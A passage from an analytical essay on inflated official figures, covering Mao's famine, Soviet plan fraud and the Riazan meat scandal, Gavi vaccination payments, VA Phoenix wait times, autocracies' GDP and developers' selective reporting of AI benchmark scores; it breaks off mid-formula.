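*Great Famine* (The Concord Review, 2025) reports that on April 9, 1959, the secretariat of the State Council, China's cabinet, sent up a table showing that 25.17 million people in fifteen provinces had no food. Mao asked the fifteen provincial secretaries to deal with it promptly, though they were the officials whose reports he needed to check. He believed the crisis would last about two months and did not relax his policy. Later that month, a report claimed that Henan and Hebei had stopped the famine from spreading.

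Mao also knew that officials exaggerated. In a letter of April 29, published as *Intra Party Correspondence* (Mao, 1959), he told officials at every level to set realistic production targets and to ignore instructions from above. But the letter did not protect officials who were honest, and three months later they saw what happened to Peng.

Bernstein (2006), in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*, thinks Mao knew enough to be fully responsible for the famine. In late 1958 Mao condemned the overwork and starvation the campaign had caused, and recognised that a major reason was the pressure on officials to prove they were not rightists. After the 1959 Lushan Conference, he revived both the campaign and the pressure. Bernstein concludes that Mao should have expected a similar or worse result and wilfully ignored what he had learned.

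Dikötter goes further in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*. He writes that Mao received many reports, knew about the horror and still pushed for more grain, ordering the Party in March 1959 to procure up to a third of all available grain. That order is hard to interpret without knowing how large Mao thought the harvest was. The state had typically taken nearly 30% in the mid-1950s, so a third would have seemed manageable if he believed the inflated harvest figures. Ó Gráda argues that Dikötter's own narrative can support the view that the leaders grasped the scale of the disaster late. He calls this "culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from deliberately starving millions.

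Ó Gráda's phrase fits the evidence best. The April 1959 table is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' claim that the central government was largely unaware of the famine. But knowing that millions of people were hungry that spring did not mean knowing that 10 million would die the following year, and Mao had punished the people who might have warned him.

### Rival explanations

Meng, Qian and Yared argued in 2015 that procurement was too inflexible. The government set quotas in advance and could not adjust them when harvests fell, so the productive provinces with the largest quotas suffered most. This would explain why so many people died in provinces that grew a lot of grain per person, such as Sichuan and Anhui. Fan and colleagues object that the system had been flexible before. From 1954 to 1958, a province whose harvest fell by 100 tonnes usually delivered 24 to 31 tonnes less,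 but in 1959 and 1960 this relationship disappeared. The two explanations are compatible, because a quota set in advance does more damage when the forecast behind it is less accurate, and false reports made the forecasts much worse.

*China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) attributed 51.7% of the fall in harvests to excessive procurement, which left farmers too weak to work well the next year, and 28.6% to the diversion of labour and other resources to industry. Communal dining accounted for 17.5% and weather for 16.2%, while greater use of modern inputs offset 15.8%. The later published version, *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang), attributed 61% to procurement and diversion together, down from about 80%, so the exact shares depend on the method.

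In both versions, the main causes were policies that false reports encouraged but did not start. The government mobilised more than 100 million peasants for irrigation and land projects in the winter of 1957–58, months before Henan announced its first wheat record. Mao was already optimistic, and officials then supplied figures that seemed to confirm his optimism, much as the employees in Prendergast's model shade their answers towards the boss's opinion.

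*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) favoured ambition over fear as the officials' motive. It compared provinces governed by full members of the Party's Central Committee with those governed by alternate members, who ranked just below and had more to gain from promotion, and found that excessive grain procurement was greater under the alternates. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) used a different method, comparing officials just above and below the cut-off between the two ranks, and again found a difference in procurement. In 2023, the editors of the *American Political Science Review* issued an expression of concern about the 2011 article. They warned that it might contain errors that made its core findings unreliable, and said that the original data were unavailable.

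The evidence for fear as a cause is stronger. He and Wu compared about 1,400 counties by how many people the Anti-Rightist Campaign had purged in each. They estimate that going from 55 victims to 226, the difference between a mildly and a heavily purged county, raised the chance that the state left people with less than 165 kilograms of grain each per year by 11 percentage points. They estimate that the same increase raised the death rate during the famine from about 26 per thousand to 28. Two earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain policy, had no such effect.

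The heavily purged counties were also more likely to publish a record yield, but only by about 2 percentage points. These comparisons probably understate the effect of fear, because officials in lightly purged counties had also heard what happened to critics.

### What could happen elsewhere

Several of these conditions can exist without a dictator. Any organisation can rank its members against one another, signal which answer the boss prefers, and ask the people who wrote a doubtful report to check it themselves. Soviet officials inflated their meat deliveries in 1959, six years after Stalin's death. Fan and colleagues also suggest a parallel with Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008. Its chief executive, Richard Fuld, had removed two chief risk managers who disagreed with him, which may have taught other employees to go along with his bets on mortgages.

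Fan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Cheng, Raina and Xiong, which found that Wall Street employees who packaged mortgages into securities were buying homes for themselves at the peak of the housing bubble. Most of these bankers apparently believed in the boom, whereas China's provincial officials knew that their harvests were poor. An auditor looking for deliberate lies might therefore have caught the officials but would have found few among the bankers. The bankers' figures needed checking against house prices and borrowers' incomes.

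The scale of the famine, though, depended on force. Farmers could not refuse to hand over grain, could not sell it privately and could not easily leave, so the state could take the food from their homes on the basis of false harvest figures. Officials who told the truth risked being sent to a labour camp, not just losing their jobs. Because nobody could overrule Mao, the policy continued until he changed his mind.

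An AI developer has no such power over its customers, who can test a model on their own work and stop paying for it. The developer's staff can resign, and rivals and journalists can publish what they find. These are the kind of independent sources China had lost, but they expose exaggerated capabilities more easily than weak safeguards.

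## Soviet plan fraud: how superiors came to tolerate false reports

In China, local leaders controlled almost every source that could have contradicted them, but the Soviet Union employed many people to catch false reports. *The Validity of Soviet Economic Statistics*, a declassified CIA article by Allen, lists those who watched a typical factory director: a chief accountant who answered to the state, a Communist Party secretary, a secret police officer with informers in the plant, and the State Bank, which audited nearly every payment. Directors falsified their reports anyway, often with the help of the people who were supposed to stop them.

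### A bonus for reaching 100%

The Soviet state set each factory and farm a production quota, called the plan, which had the force of law. According to *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010), a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. Other managers shared in these bonuses, so they also wanted the factory to meet the plan.

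A director who had produced 99% of the quota could falsely report the last 1%. Russians called this fictional output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". The files for 16 of the frauds that Harrison studied give the percentage of the plan that the manager claimed. Every claim was at least 100%, and the median was 100.9%. Going well over the plan would have earned a larger bonus, but planners would then have raised the next quota. The reports therefore bunched at the threshold, as the model of lump-sum rewards predicts.

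The buyer was in the best position to notice a false report. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of a steelworks that has to deliver 100 tons, makes 70 and reports 100. The state purchaser is 30 tons short, and so are the factories waiting for the steel, which have their own plans to meet. Any of them could expose the steelworks, so its director has to persuade the purchaser to sign for steel that never arrived. This was often easy. According to *The Data* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962), goods were so scarce that customers were happy to get anything and didn't want to offend a supplier. A purchaser who complained might get even less steel and lose the chance of receiving the missing 30 tons the next month.

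### What the archives contain

Western researchers long had to rely on the censored Soviet press and on emigrants, who described small lies as common and large ones as rare and dangerous. Allen reports that a director could "borrow" about 1% of next month's output to complete this month's plan, and no one would object. If he kept falling behind, one of the watchdogs would denounce him and take credit for uncovering a scandal.

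The frauds Harrison found in the archives were much larger. In July 1946 the government secretly ordered prosecutors to stop being lenient about pripiski, and by June 1947, 160 trials had followed. Officials sent summaries of 59 of these trials to Moscow, and those summaries form the first dataset. The second contains 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 considered proven by the Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members.

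| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average number accused per case | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Largest number accused in one case | 12 | 76 |
| Average fraud as a share of the plan | 25% (10 cases) | 22% (29 cases) |
| Average loss to the state, in rubles | 124,000 (29 cases) | 1,675,000 (46 cases) |
| Median loss to the state, in rubles | 20,000 | 329,000 |

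The average public employee earned about 570 rubles a month in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. A few very large frauds raise the average losses far above the medians.

Harrison could classify about two thirds of the party cases, some of which involved more than one method:

- **Hidden reserves (5 cases).** Managers met the plan with workers, equipment or land that the planners didn't know about. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields by leaving some of its fields out of the records.
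- **Borrowing from future output (21 cases).** Managers reported unfinished goods as finished and hoped to catch up later.
- **Simple fraud (15 cases).** Managers delivered substandard goods or invented the output. In the last days of 1960, officials in the city of Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, though they lacked plumbing and heating and some had no roof.
- **Joint ventures (23 cases).** Buyer and seller planned the fraud together, nearly always in farming.

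Tank factory no. 255, also in Cheliabinsk, shows how borrowing worked. It reported on August 31, 1943, that it had met its August plan, but it didn't finish those tanks until September 15. At the end of September it still had 44% of that month's quota to make. The provincial party secretary told the director to finish by October 5 and didn't report him. On October 2 the factory claimed to have made 100.3% of the quota, but it didn't finish until October 15. The minister had by then awarded it third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the factory hadn't earned the prize and began to complain, which probably exposed the scheme.

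Organizations that colluded could all meet their plans on paper without producing anything. In November 1960 farms in Ovruch, in western Ukraine, owed the state potatoes they didn't have. The local procurement office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons and paid them 340 rubles a ton. The farms were to deliver the potatoes in the spring or buy them back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. They had none to deliver in the spring, so they paid 1.4 million rubles for potatoes they had "sold" for 680,000, a loss of 720,000 rubles. But they could now show that they had met their quota, and the office could show that it had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned profit. People in the industrial east of Ukraine went without the potatoes.

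### Who got off lightly

The courts sent most of the people they convicted in 1946–47 to prison and sentenced four to death. Harrison estimates that each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence, and more than a year to the longest one, which presumably went to the ringleader. He also estimates that doubling the distance from Moscow added about seven months to the average, and that ringleaders tried inside the Russian republic got nearly two years less than those tried elsewhere.

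Harrison's explanation is that managers closer to the centre had better connections or ran factories that mattered more to the regime. The evidence for this is thin. The estimates use at most 58 trials, only about half of the summaries give the loss in rubles, and the effect of distance is hard to separate from that of the Russian border.

Party investigators were much more lenient than the courts, even though they examined bigger frauds. Four cases in five ended with a transfer to another post or a lighter penalty, often a reprimand, and prosecution came up in only one case in seven. In these cases, Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud, the number of people involved or the distance from Moscow.

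### Frauds that nobody reported

These cases can't show how common fraud was. The country had tens of thousands of enterprises, and a national campaign produced 160 trials. The detected frauds were also unusually large. In nine tenths of the party cases for which Harrison has a percentage, the fraud exceeded 3.4% of the plan, whereas the lies that emigrants described as normal were closer to 1%.

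Harrison uses surveys of scientists to estimate how many frauds are missing from the Soviet records. On average, 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating data and 34% to lesser offences such as dropping inconvenient results, a ratio of 1 to 17. If Soviet managers behaved similarly, 57 major frauds would imply 969 minor ones. If the authorities recorded a third of the major frauds, or 19, and only one recorded case in twenty was minor, they would have recorded one of the 969 minor frauds. But nobody knows whether Soviet managers cheated in the same proportions as scientists, and the one-third figure is a guess.

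Harrison also infers that medium-sized conspiracies were the hardest to catch. Someone who cheats alone has nobody to vouch for the false figures, and a large group is likely to include someone who talks. The records contain fewer medium-sized groups than a bell-shaped curve (on a logarithmic scale) would predict. The idea is plausible, but there is no particular reason why conspiracies should follow that curve. The counts of small, medium and large trials in the 2010 paper also add up to only 48 of the 59, so it's hard to judge how large the shortfall is.

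### Why superiors looked away

The officials best placed to stop a director from filing false reports usually gained when he succeeded. A provincial party secretary won promotion by reporting that the province had met its plans, which required its factories to report that they had met theirs. Inside the factory, the accountant and the party secretary shared the rewards and prestige. Nutter and colleagues call this a "web of mutual involvement", a phrase they take from Joseph Berliner, who interviewed Soviet emigrants.

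Even an official with nothing to gain had trouble deciding whom to punish. Few directors could meet the plan without breaking some rule, such as the ban on hoarding spare materials, and a superior who discovered a violation usually couldn't tell whether the director had acted for the factory's sake or his own. Letting everyone off would encourage selfish directors, but punishing a loyal one would lose the regime someone it had spent years training. Stalin had learned from his purges of the late 1930s how damaging such losses were, and after the war the Party usually gave its members the benefit of the doubt.

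Superiors could also use proof of misconduct, which Russians call *kompromat*, to control their subordinates. It was easy to find because everyone had broken some rule. An official could keep the evidence and use it if a subordinate became troublesome, and some preferred to promote people with a compromised past because they were easier to control. But a manager who expected to be punished for disobedience, not for lying, had no reason to report more accurately.

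Exposing a fraud might also have forced leaders to admit that the plan was impossible. Harrison argues that cheating could then be the second-best outcome for everyone, since the manager kept his bonus and leaders avoided admitting a mistake.

Informants threatened these arrangements, but the authorities rarely protected informants, despite praising them in principle. They usually accused colleagues or their own bosses, who could retaliate long before any help came from Moscow. In one case, described in an earlier draft of *Forging Success* (Harrison 2009), the former head of a prison brick factory complained that the new director had counted 345,500 unsorted bricks towards the plan. Investigators confirmed this. Another party member then accused the informant of slander, but the commission rejected the accusation.

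### Riazan promises three years' meat in one

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted the country to catch up with the United States in meat, which would mean tripling production. He chose Riazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, to lead the way because he believed it had tripled its milk yields between 1953 and 1958. According to Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, that earlier record was largely fraudulent.

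On December 30, 1958, the Riazan region's party conference pledged 75,000 tons of meat for the coming year, up from 48,400. Three days later one of Khrushchev's trusted officials arrived and asked for 150,000 tons, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. The region's party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed, and *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, put the promise on its front page. Other regions soon made similar promises.

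By October 1959 Riazan was running out of cattle. Larionov's officials phoned district leaders at night and demanded hundreds of tons of meat by morning. On December 16 the region announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons. A later investigation traced how the region had reached that total.

| Origin of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Riazan's own production | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought on other markets | 39,500 |
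| Cattle left on farms for later delivery | 31,200 |
| Meat that went round in a circle or didn't exist | 16,800 |

Buying meat elsewhere was legal. Agents went to neighbouring regions and even shops in Moscow, and spent 237 million rubles without adding to the country's meat supply.

The government let farms borrow from future deliveries. They could weigh underfed cattle, count them towards the 1959 plan, and keep them until they were fatter. Only the weight the cattle gained afterwards was supposed to count in 1960. Some farms counted the full weight in both years, and others registered animals they didn't have.

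The last row was double counting. Riazan could sell half of its above-plan meat to local people through cooperative shops, but the cooperatives sold most of it back to the farms, which delivered it to the state as new meat. A farm that delivered 10 tons, bought them back and delivered them again had supplied 20 tons on paper. This always required false receipts, and sometimes the participants exchanged receipts without moving any meat.

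The fraud required farms, shops, procurement offices and accountants to give matching accounts. In the five districts with the most double counting, Larionov had known and promoted all the party secretaries for years. Sasovo was the worst, with double-counted meat making up about a fifth of the reported total. When a state inspector found irregularities there, the district secretary told Larionov, who had the inspector fired.

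Larionov had protectors too. In October 1959 a statistical official in Moscow became suspicious because Riazan had delivered about 26,000 tons in under ten days. He sent two people to investigate, but they went home after Larionov demanded their recall. Averkii Aristov, who effectively ran the Party's bureau for the Russian republic, later admitted that he had failed to act on warnings because he trusted Larionov.

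In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a procurement office in one of the five districts, wrote to Khrushchev and to the control commission. He described a plan completed in three or four days by passing papers between shops, farms and the bank, and asked, "Where is the meat?" Within five weeks the district secretary had called a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin as a drunk and a degenerate. More than 60 local dignitaries signed a denial, and Evtiukhin backed down. Moscow had accepted a similar denial from another district, also with about 60 signatures. "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" Aristov asked afterwards. The signers were all under the same regional leadership, so the number of signatures added little to the evidence.

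### Loyalty and fear

Gorlizki argues that Riazan's fraud grew so large because Larionov's subordinates trusted him to protect them. Of 18 district secretaries close to him in 1956, 15 still had their jobs in May 1960. Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, another farming region in the meat race. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, bullied his subordinates. In 1954 and 1955, he replaced 40 district first secretaries in a region with 42 districts.

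Kirov's officials also bought in about 37,000 tons of meat in 1959. But they claimed only 3,100 tons for cattle left on farms, a tenth of Riazan's figure, and less than 1,000 tons through fictitious sales. Even when Pcheliakov raised the 1960 target to an impossible 180,000 tons, the riskiest kind of fraud remained rare. Officials who expected him to blame them had little reason to lie for him, and many people complained to Moscow about how he ran the region.

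The comparison covers only two regions, and Larionov's closer ties to Khrushchev may have made his subordinates feel safer. Still, it suggests that pressure alone doesn't produce fraud on Riazan's scale. In China, fear had pushed officials to compete in reporting false harvests, but the highest leaders there were demanding good news, so officials could exaggerate without a local protector.

### Exposure

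Riazan's farms ended up almost 350 million rubles in debt, and by the summer of 1960 Larionov could no longer suppress the reports of fraud. He killed himself on September 22, just before his dismissal. At a closed meeting in December, a member of the Party's top leadership acknowledged that Riazan had actually delivered 60,000 tons. A week later, the official version was that it had delivered about 102,000 tons, fulfilling two of the three plans it had promised. This protected Khrushchev, who had publicly vouched for Larionov.

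The Party expelled five of Riazan's leading officials but prosecuted none of them. It also dismissed many leaders in other regions, and in May 1961 the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964, the Riazan fraud was one of their charges against him.

### The law of equal cheating

Western economists estimating Soviet economic growth had to decide how to treat pripiski. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove proposed what became known as the law of "equal cheating". Nove accepted that managers overstated their output but saw no reason to think they did so more in one year than in another. If everyone always overstates by the same proportion, the reported growth rate is accurate even though the reported level of output is too high.

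Imagine an economy whose true output rises from 100 to 110.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| Overstated by 20% in both years | 120 | 132 | 10% |
| Overstated by 20%, then 30% | 120 | 143 | 19.2% |
| Overstated by 20%, then 10% | 120 | 121 | 0.8% |

In general, if true growth is g and managers overstate output by the proportions i₁ and i₂ in the two years, reported growth is

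(1 + g)(1 + i₂)/(1 + i₁) − 1.

The exaggeration cancels out of the growth rate only if managers inflate output by the same proportion each year. If they added 20 units both times, a true rise from 100 to 110, or 10%, would appear as a rise from 120 to 130, or 8.3%.

Gregory Grossman complained in 1960 that Nove's law sat on an "unmerited throne". Harrison attributes the law's dominance to its convenience and the lack of an alternative. Grossman and, later, Stephen Shenfield suggested that cheating increases with pressure, because managers have to invent more when the plan is more ambitious. Riazan fits their objection well. Its reported meat deliveries grew by 210% in 1959, but the true increase was about 24%, assuming that the 1958 figure was honest.

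Harrison's party cases also come in waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. Harrison does not think the peaks come from investigators looking harder in those years, because a crackdown should bring in many petty cases, and the average fraud was larger in years with more cases. The commission also admitted that it had neglected warnings about farming in the late 1950s. But the data record when a fraud took place, not when it was found, so some of the 1960 peak may come from the nationwide investigations that the Riazan scandal set off.

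Nove was probably closer to the truth about long periods. Nutter and colleagues doubted that overstatement had grown steadily as a share of output, except in comparison with the years before central planning. Harrison also thinks pripiski are unlikely to have distorted long-run growth rates, but warns that the figures for individual years may be wrong by unknown amounts. Soviet statisticians never revised a published figure.

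The end of central planning changed both the size and the direction of false reporting. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russian firms now had a reason to underreport output to evade taxes, though some still overreported it to get loans or subsidies. Economists could no longer be sure whether to adjust the official figures up or down.

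## Inflated figures in open societies: payments, deadlines and growth rates

Mao's China and the Soviet Union had no free press, independent courts or competing companies, so their frauds may be a poor guide to how an AI developer in California behaves. Rivals and journalists can expose the developer's exaggerations, and investors can sue. Boeing faced the same checks and its employees still misled the regulator about the 737 MAX airliner, but one company could be an exception. Vaccination counts, hospital waiting times and national growth rates offer a broader test, because outsiders have checked all three against other evidence. The people who produced these figures worked for governments rather than companies, but money or political survival often depended on what they reported, as a developer's sales can depend on a benchmark score.

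### Paying for each additional child

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, used to pay governments for each additional child they reported as vaccinated. A child counted as vaccinated after a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3).

Suppose a health ministry receives $20 for each child vaccinated above the previous year's total, and the country vaccinates 500,000 children one year and 520,000 the next. If the ministry reports the truth, it receives $400,000. If it reports 540,000, it receives $800,000. Because the money depends on the increase, exaggerating the total by less than 4% doubles the payment.

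A health ministry adds up the doses that clinics report. Researchers can also survey a sample of homes about which vaccines the children have had, and the families earn nothing by exaggerating. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared the two kinds of figures for 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. Coverage grew only half as fast as governments reported, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). In the countries that received Gavi's payments, the surveys indicated 7.4 million additional vaccinated children, while governments reported nearly 14 million (HealthDay, *Independent Audit of Global Child Immunizations Urged*).

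The payments probably explain only part of that gap. Parents lose vaccination cards and forget doses, which makes survey figures too low. Official counts also exceed surveys for other vaccines, by about as much as for DTP3, whether or not a country is eligible for Gavi's money. Honest mistakes about the number of children in a district could produce that pattern. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) found that the payment scheme itself led to a 5% overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. In the example above, an error of that size would more than double the payment.

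Governments that deceive their donors can also be deceived by their own schools. Sandefur and Glassman found that when governments replaced primary school fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates. Inventing pupils earned a school nothing when it relied on fees, but under the new system each invented pupil brought in money.

Gavi had some warning from an evaluation it commissioned in 2007, which recognised that some countries might be reporting too many vaccinations, or too few. Gavi then suspended further payments while a team of experts reviewed the evidence, and gave a seat on the team to the institute that had published the critical study. Lim and colleagues wanted permanent monitoring that was independent and open to challenge.

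Surveys can't replace the official counts, though. In a post for the Center for Global Development, Sandefur describes a trade-off between good surveys of limited relevance to governments and poor administrative data that fit their needs. A minister who has to send vaccines to 80 districts next month needs a figure for each district, and a national survey from three years ago won't provide one. So governments still rely daily on figures that clinics have a reason to inflate, and use surveys as an occasional check.

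### Fourteen days in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, aimed to see new patients within 14 days and wrote this goal into employees' performance contracts. In 2013 Sharon Helman, the director of its Phoenix hospital system, said in her self-assessment that the share of new primary-care patients seen within 14 days had risen from 32% to 50% in a year. Her performance rating earned her a 1.5% raise and an $8,495 award. Doctors' pay also depended partly on how soon their patients could get an appointment.

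For new patients, the 14 days began when a clerk created the appointment. Suppose a veteran phones on March 1, and a clerk prints the request and puts it in a drawer. On June 1 another clerk finds it and books an appointment for June 10. The veteran has waited 101 days, but the computer records 9.

Staff in Phoenix did keep such printouts in their desks, usually for days or weeks, and one clerk collected them for two or three months. Clerks also shortened the recorded waits of existing patients, which the VA measured from the date the patient wanted to be seen. The department's watchdog asked 40 clerks and supervisors how they chose this date, and 30 said they based it on when an appointment was available, which produced a recorded wait of zero days. Others "fixed" long waits by booking the same appointment again with a later desired date.

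The VA Office of Inspector General compared the reported waits with patients' records in two 2014 reports, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (May) and *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (August).

| Primary-care patients in Phoenix, 2013 | Reported | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 226 new patients | 24 days | 115 days |
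| New patients seen within 14 days (August) | 50% | 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted (June to August) | 86% | 59% |

These samples leave out everyone who was still waiting. About 1,400 veterans were on the official waiting list in April 2014, and investigators found over 3,500 more who were not on it. But at least a quarter of the 226 new patients had received some care in the meantime, for example in the emergency room. A whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting. The inspector general found 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not establish that the delays caused any deaths.

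Some of the improvement required no false entries. The 14-day measure excluded any time a new patient had spent on the official waiting list, so a clinic could improve its figure by leaving people on the list until an appointment was close. In February 2014 the head of primary care, Christopher Burke, attributed a drop in the share seen within 14 days, from 50% to 35%, to clerks becoming more efficient at moving people off the list. Burke also pointed out that the hospital was supposed to use the list only when it had no appointment within 90 days, and more than 1,000 people were on it. He asked how half of all new patients could be getting appointments within 14 days. Anyone at headquarters who knew the rule and the length of the list could have asked the same question. Burke asked a colleague whether he could just answer "smoke and mirrors" when a doctor at another VA hospital wanted to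 know how Phoenix had cut its waits so sharply.

The inspector general published its first critical report on VA scheduling in 2005. In 2008 the VA's health service rejected all nine recommendations in another report. Around the same time, investigators found that staff in Phoenix had been altering appointments to hide waits of more than 30 days. In July 2013 an analyst at the Phoenix hospital complained that it was unethical to celebrate the new figures while veterans waited weeks for someone to call them. An ethics panel recommended publishing the number of people on the waiting list alongside the good news, but the hospital did not do so.

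Hospital directors were supposed to certify each year that they followed the scheduling rules. In May 2013 the health service waived this requirement because directors resisted it, fearing that the inspector general might later find their certifications inaccurate. Their reluctance to sign strongly suggested that the figures were unreliable. The health service let them fill in a checklist instead, and 115 of 128 facilities, including Phoenix, reported that they identified and avoided improper scheduling. A year later the VA's own audit found that staff at 76% of facilities had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient wanted.

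Two Phoenix doctors, Samuel Foote and Katherine Mitchell, were the main complainants. After a congressional hearing in April 2014 and national media coverage, the inspector general received roughly 225 further allegations about Phoenix and roughly 445 about other VA facilities. Many people had evidently known or suspected something and came forward once the story was public.

The inspector general then sent teams to other hospitals without warning, so that staff could not destroy evidence or rehearse their answers. Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned two days after the May report, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Inspector General Finds Problems at US Department of Veterans Affairs Medical Facilities*. The department cancelled Helman's raise and award, removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts, and turned on a feature of its scheduling software that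 recorded who had changed an entry. In the earlier model, removing the goal lowered g, the reward for each point of exaggeration, while the software and the surprise visits raised p, the chance of detection.

But Phoenix still had more patients than it could see promptly. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Consult Management Issues at the Phoenix VA* examined new allegations from July 2015 and found that staff had improperly cancelled referrals to specialists that year. It also found that many staff were confused about the procedures, so some cancellations may have been honest mistakes.

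### Economic growth seen from space

Every government has a reason to overstate its country's economic growth, but in a democracy more people can object. The economist Luis Martinez told VOA (2022) that journalists and opposition legislators question the numbers, and that citizens can often demand official records. His paper *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) estimates how much difference these checks make.

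He used satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and is hard to fake. The study combined these measurements with official figures for gross domestic product (GDP) in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, and with ratings of political freedom by the nonprofit Freedom House. A simplified version of the method is

ln Yᵢₜ = β ln Lᵢₜ + δ(Aᵢₜ × ln Lᵢₜ) + controls + country effects + year effects.

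Yᵢₜ is the GDP that country i reports for year t, Lᵢₜ is the brightness of its lights, and Aᵢₜ is 1 for an autocracy and 0 for a democracy. When lights grow by 1%, reported GDP grows by about β% in a democracy and (β + δ)% in an autocracy. If light has the same relationship to true output under both systems, and democracies report honestly, autocracies overstate their growth by the proportion δ/β. For example, if β were 0.3 and δ were 0.105, a 10% increase in light would correspond to reported growth of about 3% in a democracy and 4% in an autocracy.

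Martinez estimates the overstatement at roughly 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After 20 years of 2% growth, an economy is 49% larger, but at 2.7% it appears to be 70% larger, so its reported output is 15% too high. Nove's law of equal cheating would not make these growth rates accurate, because the exaggeration of output grows every year.

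The gap between autocracies and democracies widens when governments have more to gain from overstating growth. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), found a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid. A country that still qualifies for aid reserved for poor countries could lose that money by looking richer.

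Martinez also examined the components of GDP. He explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that autocracies avoid inflating trade figures, which outsiders can check. They mainly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which nobody else records.

Night lights are an imperfect measure of GDP. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson warn that most of the satellites were not designed for economists, and that their data can mislead in rural areas and in comparisons over time. In a study of Indonesia, they found that the older satellite data, the kind Martinez used, were unsuitable for estimating GDP outside cities. Even within cities, the relationship between lights and GDP was twice as noisy as with data from a newer instrument.

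A systematic difference in how light relates to output could make autocracies look dishonest, though random noise alone would not. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) shows that such differences exist between countries. At the finest scales, a 1% difference in light corresponded to a difference of about 1% in economic activity in Italy and the United States, and approximately so in Brazil. In Indonesia the figure was lower, but it rose towards 1% when measured over larger areas. None of these countries is a dictatorship, so the relationship evidently varies for reasons unrelated to lying.

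Martinez found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification or the quality of statistical offices could not explain the result. There may be other differences, but they would also have to explain why trade figures show no exaggeration and why the gap grows before elections. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate more is therefore fairly strong, but the 35% figure is less certain. It is also an average, so applying it to every autocracy would unfairly discount the figures of honest ones. Because democracies serve as the baseline, the method can't detect any exaggeration that democracies and autocracies share.

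### Discovery without repair

In open societies, outsiders had a second source of information, which China had lost, and could publish what they found. But publication did not guarantee a quick repair. The VA removed its 14-day scheduling goal nine years after the inspector general's first report on the problem. The original incentives also remained, because ministries still wanted Gavi's money and hospital directors still wanted good ratings.

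Vaccination and economic growth figures could be checked against surveys and satellite data that others had already collected for their own purposes. Phoenix had no such second source, so investigators used their legal powers to reconstruct the true waits from patients' records and to go through more than a million emails. An AI developer's safeguards are more like the Phoenix waiting list, since most of the evidence about them is on the company's own computers and few outsiders have the right to see it.

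## How capability scores are raised without raising capability

A benchmark score can be accurate and still mislead, because the developer usually decides which model to enter, what tools it gets, how many attempts it has and which results to publish. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company released Llama 4 in April 2025, later admitted that the model's results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could have been genuine, but customers couldn't get a single model that had earned them all.

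### The best of 27

Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested versions of it on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million Arena contests and 243 models from 42 developers. From January to March 2025 they also sampled live contests to look for unreleased models under false names. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and none from universities. Arena would publish a score only for the version a developer released. The version Meta released took second place, according to the paper's conference abstract, which doesn't name the company. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a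 smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard. They began investigating when Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rival models.

Testing many variants raises the published score even if they are all equally good. Suppose every variant has the same true rating μ and a measured rating of μ + σε. Here ε is a random error drawn from the standard bell curve, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. If Φ(z) is the probability that one error is below z, the probability that all n errors are below z is Φ(z)ⁿ. The largest error therefore averages

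mₙ = ∫ z · nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz,

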